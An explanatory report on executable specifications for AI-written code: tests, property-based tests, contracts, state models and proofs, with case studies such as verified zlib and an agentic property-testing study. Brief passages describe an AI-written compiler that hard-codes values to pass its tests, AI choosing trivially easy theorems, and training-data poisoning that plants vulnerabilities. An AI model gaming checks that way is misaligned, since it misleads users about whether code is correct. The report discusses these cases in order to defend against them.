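# Executable specifications for AI-assisted systems: writing, checking and maintaining them, and stating what they guarantee

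## What an executable specification is and why AI-written software needs one

An executable specification is a statement of what software must do, written so that a machine can check the software against it. The simplest kind is a test, which gives an input and the output the program must return for it. More demanding kinds include rules that must hold for every input, models of how a system may move from one state to the next, and theorems. Programmers wrote all of these long before language models could write code. They matter more now because AI systems produce software faster than people can read it, and anyone who can't read the code needs another way to tell whether it is right.

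*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. Verification tools have had decades to mature, but they are no use when nobody has written down what the code should do.

Lahiri's example of the difficulty is a request of a few words: remove the duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single 2 left in. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with the 2 gone altogether. A language model typically answers with one line of Python that produces [1, 2, 3, 4]. The line runs, looks right, and is wrong for everybody who wanted [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri calls this distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. (Intent is what the people responsible want, before anyone has put it in checkable form.)

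### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Most specifications of ordinary code use three kinds of condition. For a function that withdraws money from an account, they might look like this:

- Precondition, which must hold of the inputs and state before the operation: `0 < amount <= balance`
- Postcondition, which must hold of the result when the operation ends: `balance == old_balance - amount`
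- Invariant, which must hold in every state the system can reach: `balance >= 0`

If the balance starts at zero or above and nobody withdraws more than there is, subtracting the amount can't push the balance below zero, so a withdrawal preserves the invariant. A verifier, a program that checks a proof that code meets a specification, does this kind of reasoning mechanically. The precondition excludes requests for more than the balance, so the specification allows the function to do anything with them until somebody specifies that case too.

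### Tests, runtime assertions and proofs

If the user in the earlier list example wanted the 2 removed entirely, a test could specify one case: `remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4])` must equal `[1, 3, 4]`. The typical AI-written function fails this test. But a test on `[1, 3, 4]`, which has no duplicates, passes whichever meaning the programmer had in mind, so the wrong function would pass a test suite made up of such lists. Tests cover finitely many inputs and can reveal an error only if one of them triggers it. Property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, makes finding such an input more likely but has the same limit.

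An assertion is a condition that the computer evaluates while the program runs. Lahiri's postcondition for the example, with the names changed, takes two lines of Python:

```
assert all(items.count(x) == 1 for x in output)
assert all(x in output for x in items if items.count(x) == 1)
```

Everything in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and everything that occurs exactly once in the input must reach the output. The AI-written function violates the first line, because its output contains a 2 and the input contains two of them. No one had to work out the expected answer beforehand, so the assertion can stay in the live system and check every call on whatever data arrives. It costs some running time, and it catches a fault only when the fault happens, which for a payment may be late. (These two lines aren't quite complete either. They would accept [1, 1, 3, 4].)

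A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, before the program has run on any of them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) gives an example. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops the proof assistant Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove theorems about the result. The main theorem, which no test suite could establish, is that for any data under 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original.

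The theorem still proves much less than "the library works". De Moura explains the size limit as an artefact of how the AI built its proof, but it is a precondition, so the theorem covers nothing larger. It also does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs its proof envelope (the exact claim with all its conditions) and a limitation statement (a plain account of what remains unshown).

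De Moura regards testing and proof as complementary but thinks AI shifts the balance towards proof, for two reasons. First, some faults don't show up in a program's output. An encryption library can return correct answers on every test while its running time varies with the secret key, which lets an attacker with precise timing measurements work out the key. Second, an AI can write code tailored to the tests. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and de Moura reports that it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A sufficiently adversarial system can do something similar against any fixed testing strategy. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true once the theorem is fixed, but an AI that gets to choose the theorem can pick an easy one that satisfies the verifier and guarantees the user very little.

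In practice teams mix these methods, from a handful of tests up to a full specification with proof, depending on what a failure would cost. Five tools come up constantly in the work at the proving end:

- Dafny is a programming language with built-in notation for specifications and a verifier that checks the code against them.
- Verus proves, before the program runs, that code in the systems language Rust meets its specification on every possible execution.
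- Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a program in which a person or an AI builds a proof step by step while a small kernel checks each step.
- Rocq is a proof assistant that grew out of work by Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet in 1984, and older literature calls it Coq, as the Rocq Team's *About The Rocq Prover* explains.
- TLA+ is a mathematical language for modelling systems, especially ones with many parts running at once, and Lamport, in *My TLA+ Home Page*, recommends it for removing design errors that are expensive to correct in code.

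### Must the specification itself run?

People mix up two senses of "executable". The Python postcondition is executable in the narrow sense, because it is code that runs. A TLA+ specification doesn't run that way. It describes which behaviours the system may show, and it is executable in the broader sense that a machine can work on it. *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a TLA+ specification for a program that settles the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody in 2024 knew how to write that program. Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, names two tools that work on TLA+ specifications, a proof checker and the more popular TLC, a model checker that searches the states of a model for one that breaks a stated rule.

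Researchers once disagreed about whether specifications should be executable in the narrow sense. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against restricting specification languages to constructs that a machine can execute. Fuchs (1992) answered them in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* and fairly summarized their case. They argued that a specification should state properties and leave out algorithms, that an executable language can't express every property, and that proving something general about a specification is more useful than running it on a few cases. They also argued that an executable specification tends to overcommit, because it returns one particular answer where several would do, and that implementers are tempted to copy its structure. These problems also make it harder to verify an implementation built on different data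 structures.

Fuchs replied to Hayes and Jones by making their own examples run. They had specified sorting as finding an arrangement of the input that is in order. Fuchs wrote nearly the same words in a logic language, and the computer then tries arrangements until it finds an ordered one. This works but is extremely slow, because even ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements. Fuchs didn't mind the slowness, because the specification was never meant to serve as the finished software.

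Hayes and Jones defined the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a common divisor such that no greater natural number is also a common divisor. A computer can't check every greater number, because there are infinitely many. Fuchs therefore limited the search to numbers no larger than the first input, since nothing larger could divide it. This keeps the structure of the definition, but it is a mistake if zero counts as a natural number. Every number divides zero, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5 is 5, but a search that stops at 0 never reaches it. Hayes and Jones had said that making this definition executable would require reasoning about the problem. Such reasoning can introduce errors like this one.

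Hayes and Jones didn't really answer Fuchs's point that no formal method can check whether a formal specification matches what people informally want. People have to judge that themselves, and they judge better when they can try the specification out. Fuchs conceded that running a specification contributes little to verifying the eventual implementation against it. Gravell and Henderson (1996) used execution to validate the published specification of a commercial package, and concluded in *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful* that running a specification can be very valuable as a supplement to inspection and proof. The technical obstacle has also shrunk. *agile specifications* (2009) already suggested that two decades of advances might make it possible to execute specifications of the kind Hayes and Jones had in mind.

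AI has partly revived Fuchs's side of the argument. He thought it usually infeasible to check that a runnable specification and an implementation always agree. De Moura now proposes a way to do this, in which a person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. The old objection about overcommitment still applies, because the fast program must reproduce every arbitrary choice in the slow one.

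From here on, we use "executable specification" broadly to mean any statement of required behaviour that a machine can check against the software, by running it or by proof.

### Why the standard has to come from outside

Suppose one AI writes a function, another reviews it, and nobody has written a specification. The reviewer has the code and perhaps some tests written by the first AI. It may well spot clumsy or broken code, but it can't tell whether competent code solves the wrong problem, because the file doesn't record what the function was meant to do.

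Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, turns this into a hypothesis about correlated errors. A second judge helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. If each judge gets a fraction p of cases wrong, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both get the same case wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 10 percent and the errors are uncorrelated, both judges get 1 case in 100 wrong. With perfect correlation, this rises to 1 in 10, and the second judge adds nothing. Models in the same family share an architecture, training data and a reward signal, so Zietsman expects their errors to be correlated. Using a reviewer model from another company should lower the correlation, but that model would still be comparing code with code.

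Zietsman offers two further hypotheses: that writing specifications turns an open-ended problem into one an expert can analyse, and that specifications can't catch a limited set of defects, some of which suit AI review. Both are supported mainly by argument, with little data. Three small experiments tested the correlated-error hypothesis, each using five Python functions with one planted bug in each function. AI reviewers examined every function five times without a specification, and a set of scenarios (concrete examples of required behaviour that run as tests) separately checked the same code.

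Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error and a wrong leap-year rule, in every review. This did not fit the hypothesis, so Zietsman narrowed it to bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a trade and used such bugs in the next experiment. The first run was flawed because comments in the code stated the conventions, which gave Claude a specification. With neutral comments, Claude caught three of the bugs in every review and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the fifth, a function that interpolated interest rates linearly where bond markets do it log-linearly.

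The third experiment had four models review code containing new bugs of this kind. By a count of Zietsman's results, 57 of the 100 reviews found the bug. No model caught a violation of a medical coding rule about which diagnosis may come first. Another function swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini caught this, and it did so in all five of its reviews. Claude presented the swapped figures as the correct international rule in all five of its reviews.

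The scenarios caught every bug, but this is weak evidence because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Zietsman acknowledges this and adds that two of the four reviewers came from the Anthropic family and that the results are only directional. Because the bugs were planted, the experiments show that reviewers miss mistakes, but they don't test the hypothesis that when a model makes a mistake, another model from the same family will miss it. The models also date from early 2026, and newer ones may well have learned the coding rule.

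Evidence from other work is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that carries over to code, better models alone won't solve the problem of shared errors. But in the same paper, the findings of reviews by a single model overlapped by only 52.2 percent, so even a repeat review turns up something new.

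*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a study by Mahmud, gives stronger evidence against Zietsman. Twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a hardware design language, and all but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy ones. They also rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones, and these false alarms were the usual failure. Acting on false alarms can break working code, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges a review by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts the reviewer's regressions separately from its fixes. False alarms are also a different reason to want a specification, because something has to settle which alarms are real.

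So the experiments modestly support the correlated-error hypothesis, but the size of the effect in everyday code is unknown. The argument for an outside standard doesn't depend on it. Zietsman's strongest example is a bug that violates only an unpublished internal policy, which no public experiment can test. No reviewer, however capable, can infer that policy from code that ignores it. De Moura adds a security reason. Someone who poisons a model's training data, or compromises access to it, could slip subtle vulnerabilities into everything the model writes. A specification that defines "correct" independently of the model lets defenders check the code against a standard the attacker didn't write.

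That independence is easy to lose. If the model that misread the request also writes the tests, the tests will contain the same misreading and the code will pass them. A 2025 study of test generation that Zietsman cites found a similar problem, in which AI-written test suites mirrored the error patterns of the model that produced them. An AI can draft a specification well, but Lahiri points out that only the user can settle whether it is the right one.

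### Software that AI writes and software that contains AI

All of this concerns software written by an AI, which is ordinary code. The converted zlib contains no neural network, and a theorem about it means the same as it would if a person had written the code.

Software that uses a trained model when it runs poses a different problem from software written by AI, though many systems are both, since AI agents now write programs that call AI models. For example, a program might send insurance claims to a language model and act on the replies. Part of its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can write a postcondition for interpreting a claim correctly the way one can for a withdrawal. A team can still specify the code around the model, for instance by requiring a person's approval for any payment above a set limit, whatever the model returns. A proof that the code enforces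 this rule is useful, but it is not evidence that the model interprets claims correctly.

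## Choosing what to specify and how completely

A team has to choose which behaviour to specify and how much effort to put into each specification. Even a perfect proof is of little use if it covers behaviour nobody was worried about. A rule that no large payment goes out without a person's approval is worth specifying, because breaking it costs real money. Most of the rest of the program may not justify the same effort.

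### From a few tests to generated code

Lahiri arranges specifications in a range, from a handful of tests to restricted languages from which a tool generates correct code.

The tests that take the least effort to write belong where a request is most likely to be misunderstood. A research system called TiCoder finds these places by having a language model write several candidate programs and looking for inputs that give different outputs. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user decides whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep the repeated 2. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it.

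This method requires the user to answer a few yes-or-no questions, and generating the candidates takes a lot of computing for large pieces of code. The answers rule out only the misreadings that the questions cover. If every candidate is based on the same misreading of the request, TiCoder finds no disagreement and generates no questions. A few tests are enough for a script whose owner will look at the output and can easily fix a mistake.

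A partial contract states some of what must hold and leaves the rest open. For example, the invariant `balance >= 0` rules out overdrawn accounts but not payments to the wrong person. A programmer can add it as an assertion in minutes, in whatever language the program already uses. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant for a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. AI can also draft contracts. In 2024 work on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, though current models may do better.

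A partial contract is easy to overrate. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) gives a property-based test for sorting that generates lists of integers and checks that no element of the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes this test. A complete contract would also require the result to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

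Assertions are enough when a system can safely stop if one fails. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment and investigate. Software that steers an aircraft can't halt mid-flight, so its developers need evidence that it behaves correctly before it runs.

A team should decide separately how much of the behaviour the specification covers and on how many inputs the machine checks it, two questions that Lahiri's range mixes. A proof covers every input but may establish only a very modest property. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier, and the verifier discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. For every protocol stack, the main result was only that the code had no run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. The module for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, passed every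 proof with two fields swapped in the formula for its session keys, because nobody had specified their order. The mistake surfaced when the module exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

Language models can now prove modest properties of programs quickly and for little money. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean and asking language models to prove four properties of a decoding table the decompressor builds, including the table's size and the number of entries for each symbol. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. By comparison, the team that verified the seL4 microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation.

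The four properties still don't determine the table, because shuffling its rows would preserve all of them but turn valid files into garbage. Three sample tables in the format's standard, which the author uses as unit tests, would catch most such mistakes. This illustrates Lahiri's point that the forms complement one another.

A full functional specification determines the right result for every valid input, so a proof against it rules out every result that violates the specification. Of the code Philipp's agents wrote, mainly the components with simple mathematics, such as hash functions and AES encryption, reached this level. A growing share of the effort goes into the specification. Livshits warns that a full specification of a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

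Proof is also difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software repositories with human-reviewed specifications and asked them to write the code and prove it correct. In August 2026 the best agent fully solved 27. The failures were concentrated on mathematical theories specific to one repository and on rules that span several modules or parts of a protocol, and proving these takes more than combining local proofs.

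Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, show how much a very strong specification can guarantee and how much proof it requires. With AI agents writing the proofs, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, any output must be `hello world` or one of a list of errors. The system could also print nothing, because the theorem doesn't guarantee progress. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process learning another's data.

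So even this specification is partial, and whenever somebody calls a specification full, a team should ask what it is full with respect to. The effort makes sense for a component that has a settled definition and that much other software relies on, especially if its wrong answers would go unnoticed.

At the far end of Lahiri's range, the specification replaces the program. In 3DGen, AI agents read the prose standard for a network format and describe the format in 3D, a small language designed for such descriptions. EverParse then turns the description into a provably correct parser in C or Rust. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Building the language and its verified compiler is worthwhile only for a kind of component that many projects need, but once they exist, each new format needs only a description. The method rules out mismatches between the description and the code,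 but if the agents misread the standard, the parser will implement their mistake.

Lahiri's range doesn't include state models as a separate category. They suit systems where the order of events can cause harm, but writing them for existing software has taken a lot of work. *Specula* (2026) describes a system of AI agents meant to reduce that work by writing the models from the code and checking them automatically.

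### A procedure that starts from harm

Lahiri argues that the value of a specification is the number of bugs it prevents, and lists ranking specifications by that value as an open problem. Teams therefore have to use judgement. They do better to start from what could go wrong than from what looks easy to prove:

1. List the harms the software could do, including harm caused by an attacker and harm from the software being unavailable.
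2. For each harm, find the behaviour that would cause it.
3. Ask whether anyone can state that behaviour precisely enough for two people to agree, about any given run, whether it happened.
4. Choose the weakest form of specification that would catch the behaviour before the harm is done.

Suppose the software moves money between accounts at one bank. One harm is that money disappears because a transfer changes the total of all balances. That behaviour is easy to state. Property-based tests will probably find such a fault, and an assertion inside the transaction can cancel the transfer before it takes effect.

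Another harm is that a customer pays twice because the app loses its connection and resends the request. The precise rule is that each request changes the balances at most once. A test can check this by sending the same request twice in a row. But if two servers can handle the copies at the same time, the fault depends on timing that a test may never reproduce, so this rule calls for a state model.

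Customers might also misread their statements. Nobody can define "easy to misread" precisely enough for step 3, so the bank has to try the statements out on people. It can still specify part of what makes a statement clear, such as showing every amount with its currency.

The weakest adequate form of specification is the right choice because specifications take time to review and maintain, and a team that proves everything about one function may have no time left for the others. When several harms share a cause, one stronger specification can take less work than several weak ones. If an attacker chooses the inputs, a few examples are not an adequate specification.

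The verified zlib from the previous section shows what can happen when proofs don't cover the code where failures would do harm. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, its author had Claude attack the library, using tools that fed it malformed files in more than 105 million runs. The attack found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code. But a 156-byte archive that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, because the archive reader, which had no proofs, tried to reserve that much memory.

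If the developers had started by listing possible harms, "a stranger sends us a malicious file" would have been near the top and would have directed them to the code that opens archives. They needed a rule that the reader never reserves memory for more data than the file can supply. Enforcing it takes one comparison with the file's size, which the ordinary unzip program already makes. The round-trip theorem was much harder to prove and does not prevent this harm.

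### Properties that are easy to state, and some that are not

Some properties are easy to state because they don't require anyone to describe how the software works. Each also has a cheap way of being true of bad software, so it needs a companion:

- **Data survives compression and decompression.** Two functions with matching mistakes satisfy this and can't read anyone else's files. The swapped SSH keys would have escaped a similar check, since two copies of the faulty module would have agreed with each other. Fixed examples from a standard, or a trial against independent software, cover this gap.
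- **Money is conserved.** A transfer to the wrong account conserves money perfectly well, so the team also needs a rule about who receives it.
- **The program doesn't crash.** This needs almost no specification, and a machine can try millions of inputs. A program that returns nonsense passes.
- **The system refuses access to people without permission.** A system that refuses everybody satisfies this rule. At least one test should show that a permitted request succeeds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest a similar check for their own theorem: run xv6, type the command and see that it prints something.

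Conservation works well as a specification partly because a single number captures it. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a single-author case study in online banking, leaves open whether its method extends as cleanly to security or to guarantees that something eventually happens, neither of which has such a number.

Usefulness, good layout and fair treatment are harder to specify. Panchekha, a computer scientist who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels, and that the lower ones can be precise even when the top one can't. Nobody knows how to formalize an attractive page, but once a designer has decided that the footer has three columns of links on the left, a program can check for them. Panchekha also gives the example of a machine that treats cancer with neutrons. No one can prove that it cures cancer,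 but people can prove that the beam turns on and off when it should.

Philipp advises teams to "turn soft properties into hard checks" and gives the example of encryption code whose running time must not depend on the secret key. That property was already precise and lacked only a convenient check. But Philipp concedes that no proof obligation expresses whether an interface feels smooth. A limit on response time would help, but an interface that responds instantly can still be awful to use.

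With fairness, people also disagree about the goal. A lender could require that changing only an applicant's name never changes the decision. This is precise and worth testing, yet a program could satisfy it and still disadvantage a group through postcodes, and whether that is unfair may itself be in dispute. De Moura points out that specifications for systems such as medical devices and voting machines encode values, and that making them public exposes those choices to scrutiny without settling them. (Properties of trained models raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

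### Does most software have a specification to write down?

Mike Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that for most software, no precise and coherent specification can be written. When Galois, which does formal verification, asks clients for a specification, some produce two slides and others produce 7,000 pages of requirements. When the verifiers report that the system contradicts the document, the client replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago.

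Dodds calls compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels "naturally formalizable". Their specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary, broad agreement and little need to change. In Dodds's example, formally verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it, whereas nobody could say what verifying a web browser would formally mean. Dodds thinks naturally formalizable systems are a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

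The main evidence comes from the PDF document format, which proved hard to specify despite having a maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. Galois couldn't classify most of the files in a large collection of PDFs as either good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification matched neither what real readers do nor what the team thought readers should do.

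Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a program's source code is already a precise description of its behaviour. Dodds does show that a description with all the useful qualities, above all agreement and stability, may be unobtainable. PDF is also a special case, because it is difficult to specify only in that many independent parties have to agree. A company that owns the only implementation of its system can decide what the correct behaviour is. The harder problem, according to Dodds, is that the company's engineers often haven't thought about the question and may not need to. Making proof easier doesn't help with this, and Dodds notes that even Claude can't tell us what to want.

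Events since 2025 fit the argument fairly well. Dodds predicted that once proofs became easy to produce, people would verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Proofs have become much easier to produce, and the kernel, the encryption code and the compression library are all close to the niche Dodds described. Thirty of the repositories in Vero come from popular Python libraries, but they are weak evidence against Dodds because Ye and colleagues chose repositories that they could feasibly translate into Lean. Results on those repositories tell us little about a sprawling business application.

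Software can benefit from a partial specification. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, recommend specifications that can serve as test oracles, meaning that a computer can determine whether the specification allows a given behaviour of the system. Such a specification can be a few assertions in an ordinary programming language. A team can begin with one part of the system, extend the specification as it proves useful, and attempt a proof later if it wants more assurance. Each step brings some benefit, whereas traditional proof-centred methods tended to be all or nothing.

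A machine can run executable specifications against the software and expose any mismatch. This makes them less open to Dodds's complaint that most systems already have too many partial specifications, none of which match, though the complaint is fair when the specifications are slide decks.

Dodds accepts much of the reply. He agrees that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functionality, and he praises test cases as partial specifications that are immediately useful and take little effort. His argument gives no reason to avoid specifying that money is conserved or that the neutron beam turns off.

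Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod disagree with Dodds mainly about whether it helps when a specification raises a question nobody has considered. They think this is perhaps the greatest benefit of writing one, and they cite PDF as a case where the lack of a precise specification led to misunderstandings that are now expensive or even impossible to fix. Dodds thinks such questions are often a drawback, because the client has never thought about the situation and wants to know how long the work will take. He doubts that starting every system from a rigorous specification would be worth the money.

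Each seems right about a different kind of software. When many organisations implement the same format or language, they will each answer an open question differently, so it is worth settling early. Most open questions can stay open if one company owns an application and redesigns it every few months, except those on which a serious harm depends. The procedure above is meant to find those exceptions.

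### Matching components to forms

These are starting points, and a component whose failure would do unusual harm needs something stronger.

| Component | What to specify first | Form that is usually enough | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off script or internal report | The ambiguous cases in the request | A few tests that the user approves | All other inputs |
| Payments and other business rules | Conservation of money, approval limits, correct recipient | Property-based tests, with assertions before each action takes effect | Whether the rules themselves are sensible |
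| Compression and data storage | Recovery of the original data | Property-based tests or a proof, with fixed examples from the standard | Speed and compressed size |
| Encryption and hashing | The exact function in the standard | Full functional specification with proof, published examples and timing checks | Whether the algorithm itself is secure |
| Parser for a standard binary format | The format itself | A restricted language that generates the parser, if one exists; otherwise proof of no run-time errors and many malformed inputs | Misreadings of the standard |
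| Network protocol or distributed system | States the system must never reach | State model, with trials against independent software | Whether the code matches the model |
| Access control | Refusal of forbidden requests | Proof or assertions for the code that decides, with tests of permitted requests | Whether the policy is right |
| User interface | Specific design decisions, such as a confirmation before deletion | Tests of those decisions, and trials with people | Whether people find it useful or pleasant |
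| Component with a trained model inside | Limits on what the surrounding code may do with the model's output | Assertions or a proof for the surrounding code | Whether the model's judgements are correct |

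## Writing the specification: examples, properties, contracts and models

Moving money between two accounts is simple enough to specify in every form, but it is still easy to get wrong. If account A holds 100, account B holds 50, and a customer sends 30 from A to B, then A should end up with 70 and B with 80. In the code below, `balance` is a table of account balances, and `transfer(balance, src, dst, amount)` is the function to specify, which moves `amount` from account `src` to account `dst`.

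### An example test

```
def test_transfer():
    balance = {"A": 100, "B": 50}
    transfer(balance, "A", "B", 30)
    assert balance == {"A": 70, "B": 80}
```

Anyone at the bank can read this and confirm that 70 and 80 are the right numbers. The test rejects a function that does nothing or sends the money the wrong way, but it accepts one that always moves 30, whatever amount the customer enters. A second example with another amount would catch that, but somebody has to think of each example. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either.

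### A property-based test

The property-based version leaves the choice of inputs to Hypothesis, a Python library:

```
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

@given(a=st.integers(0, 1000), b=st.integers(0, 1000),
       amount=st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_total(a, b, amount):
    assume(amount <= a)
    balance = {"A": a, "B": b}
    transfer(balance, "A", "B", amount)
    assert balance["A"] + balance["B"] == a + b
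```

The `@given` lines describe the inputs to generate, `assume` discards those in which A can't afford the payment, and the last line is the rule. Hypothesis looks for inputs that break it and then simplifies any it finds, so the programmer sees a small failing case. The programmer doesn't have to work out expected results such as 70 and 80, but the rule is weaker than the example, because a function that does nothing leaves the total unchanged and passes.

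The description of the inputs matters as much as the rule. This test always pays from A to B, so it never covers a payment from an account to itself. In September 2020 an attacker used such payments to steal about $8 million through iToken, a blockchain program whose code read both balances before changing either. If an account holding 100 sent 30 to itself, the code stored 100 − 30 = 70 and then overwrote it with 100 + 30 = 130. Two audits had missed the mistake, a single misplaced line. According to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*, the attacker returned the money after getting caught.

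*Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) tested the faulty code against almost the same rule as above, that no call may change the sum of all balances except calls that create or destroy tokens. The tool produced a self-transfer as its smallest counterexample. A test aimed at self-transfers would also have found the bug, but somebody would have had to suspect the bug to write that test. Milo and colleagues knew which bug they were looking for, so their result is weak evidence that a team in 2020 would have found it.

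When they searched another program for unknown bugs, they wrote two generators for each operation, one producing only calls that should succeed and the other producing calls that would probably fail. The `assume` line above discards every request for too much money, so that test never checks whether `transfer` refuses anything.

Property-based tests may add little to good examples. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compared the two in four modules using 366 mutants, or copies of a program with a small deliberate fault. The property-based tests caught only three mutants that the hand-written examples missed. Some tests are weak because the fault also changes the expected answer, as when a test calculates the correct balance with the same faulty helper function that `transfer` uses. When the expected answers in one module were fixed so that they no longer changed with the fault, the same 13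 tests caught 21 mutants instead of 12. Four modules are too few to settle whether property-based tests add much, and an earlier study of 40 Python projects, which the paper cites, found far less overlap between the two kinds of test.

### An agent that proposes properties

Most programmers find it hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave this job to an AI agent. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it works through six steps:

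1. Identify the target, which can be a Python module, file or function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that this material supports.
4. Write them as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests and examine the results. After a failure, decide whether the code or the test is wrong. After a pass, check that the test was meaningful.
6. Report any genuine bug, with a short script that reproduces it.

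The prompt lists patterns to look for, and several of them fit transfers. Sending 30 to B and back should restore the balances to 100 and 50 (a round trip). Two payments that A can afford should give the same balances in either order. Sending 10 and then 20 should have the same effect as sending 30. This last property is metamorphic, meaning that it relates two results without requiring anyone to know the correct value of either. A function that does nothing satisfies all three properties, but it would fail a comparison with a simpler implementation, which is another pattern on the list.

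The prompt restricts the agent to testing properties that are stated in the code's documentation or comments, or that other code relies on, because testing properties that merely seem plausible can cause false alarms.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 70 percent. The sample also excluded the fifth of reports that an AI grader had scored lowest, so the share among all 984 is probably lower. The two reviewers agreed only modestly on which reports were valid bugs before they discussed them.

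The researchers put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, excluding the human time needed to sort valid reports from invalid ones. When they later vetted serious bugs before reporting them, expert review took an average of an hour per bug. Ranking the reports helps with the sorting. Of the 21 reports the AI grader gave full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

One valid report concerned NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which the distribution can't produce. The agent's fix was wrong, so the researchers wrote another, which the maintainers merged. In another package, a function meant to split a dictionary into chunks kept returning the first chunk. The agent caught this by testing that the chunks together made up the original dictionary.

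The fifth step was also useful. One test passed at first, but on reflection the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. Without the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

Some false alarms came from reasonable but wrong assumptions about what the code was meant to do. In one, the agent reported a bug because a function that computes the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that they intended this, because the calendars differ. A better model might make fewer such mistakes, but only the maintainers can decide what the function should do.

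*PROGRESS* (2026) generated 880 properties for Java methods from their intended behaviour, and 93 percent of them passed on the existing program. The method discarded the other 64 as false positives, though some could have been catching real bugs. The pass rate shows only that the properties seldom reject the existing code, and a property that accepts everything would also pass. Deriving properties from intent still has a clear advantage over deriving them from the code's current output, because tests based on that output treat any existing fault as correct.

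### Three versions of a contract

In the contract below, `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` a postcondition, and `old(x)` means the value of x before the call.

```
requires amount <= balance[src]

# Version 1: the total is unchanged
ensures balance[src] + balance[dst] == old(balance[src]) + old(balance[dst])

# Version 2 adds: no balance is negative
ensures balance[src] >= 0 and balance[dst] >= 0

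# Version 3 adds: each balance changes by exactly the amount
ensures balance[src] == old(balance[src]) - amount
ensures balance[dst] == old(balance[dst]) + amount
```

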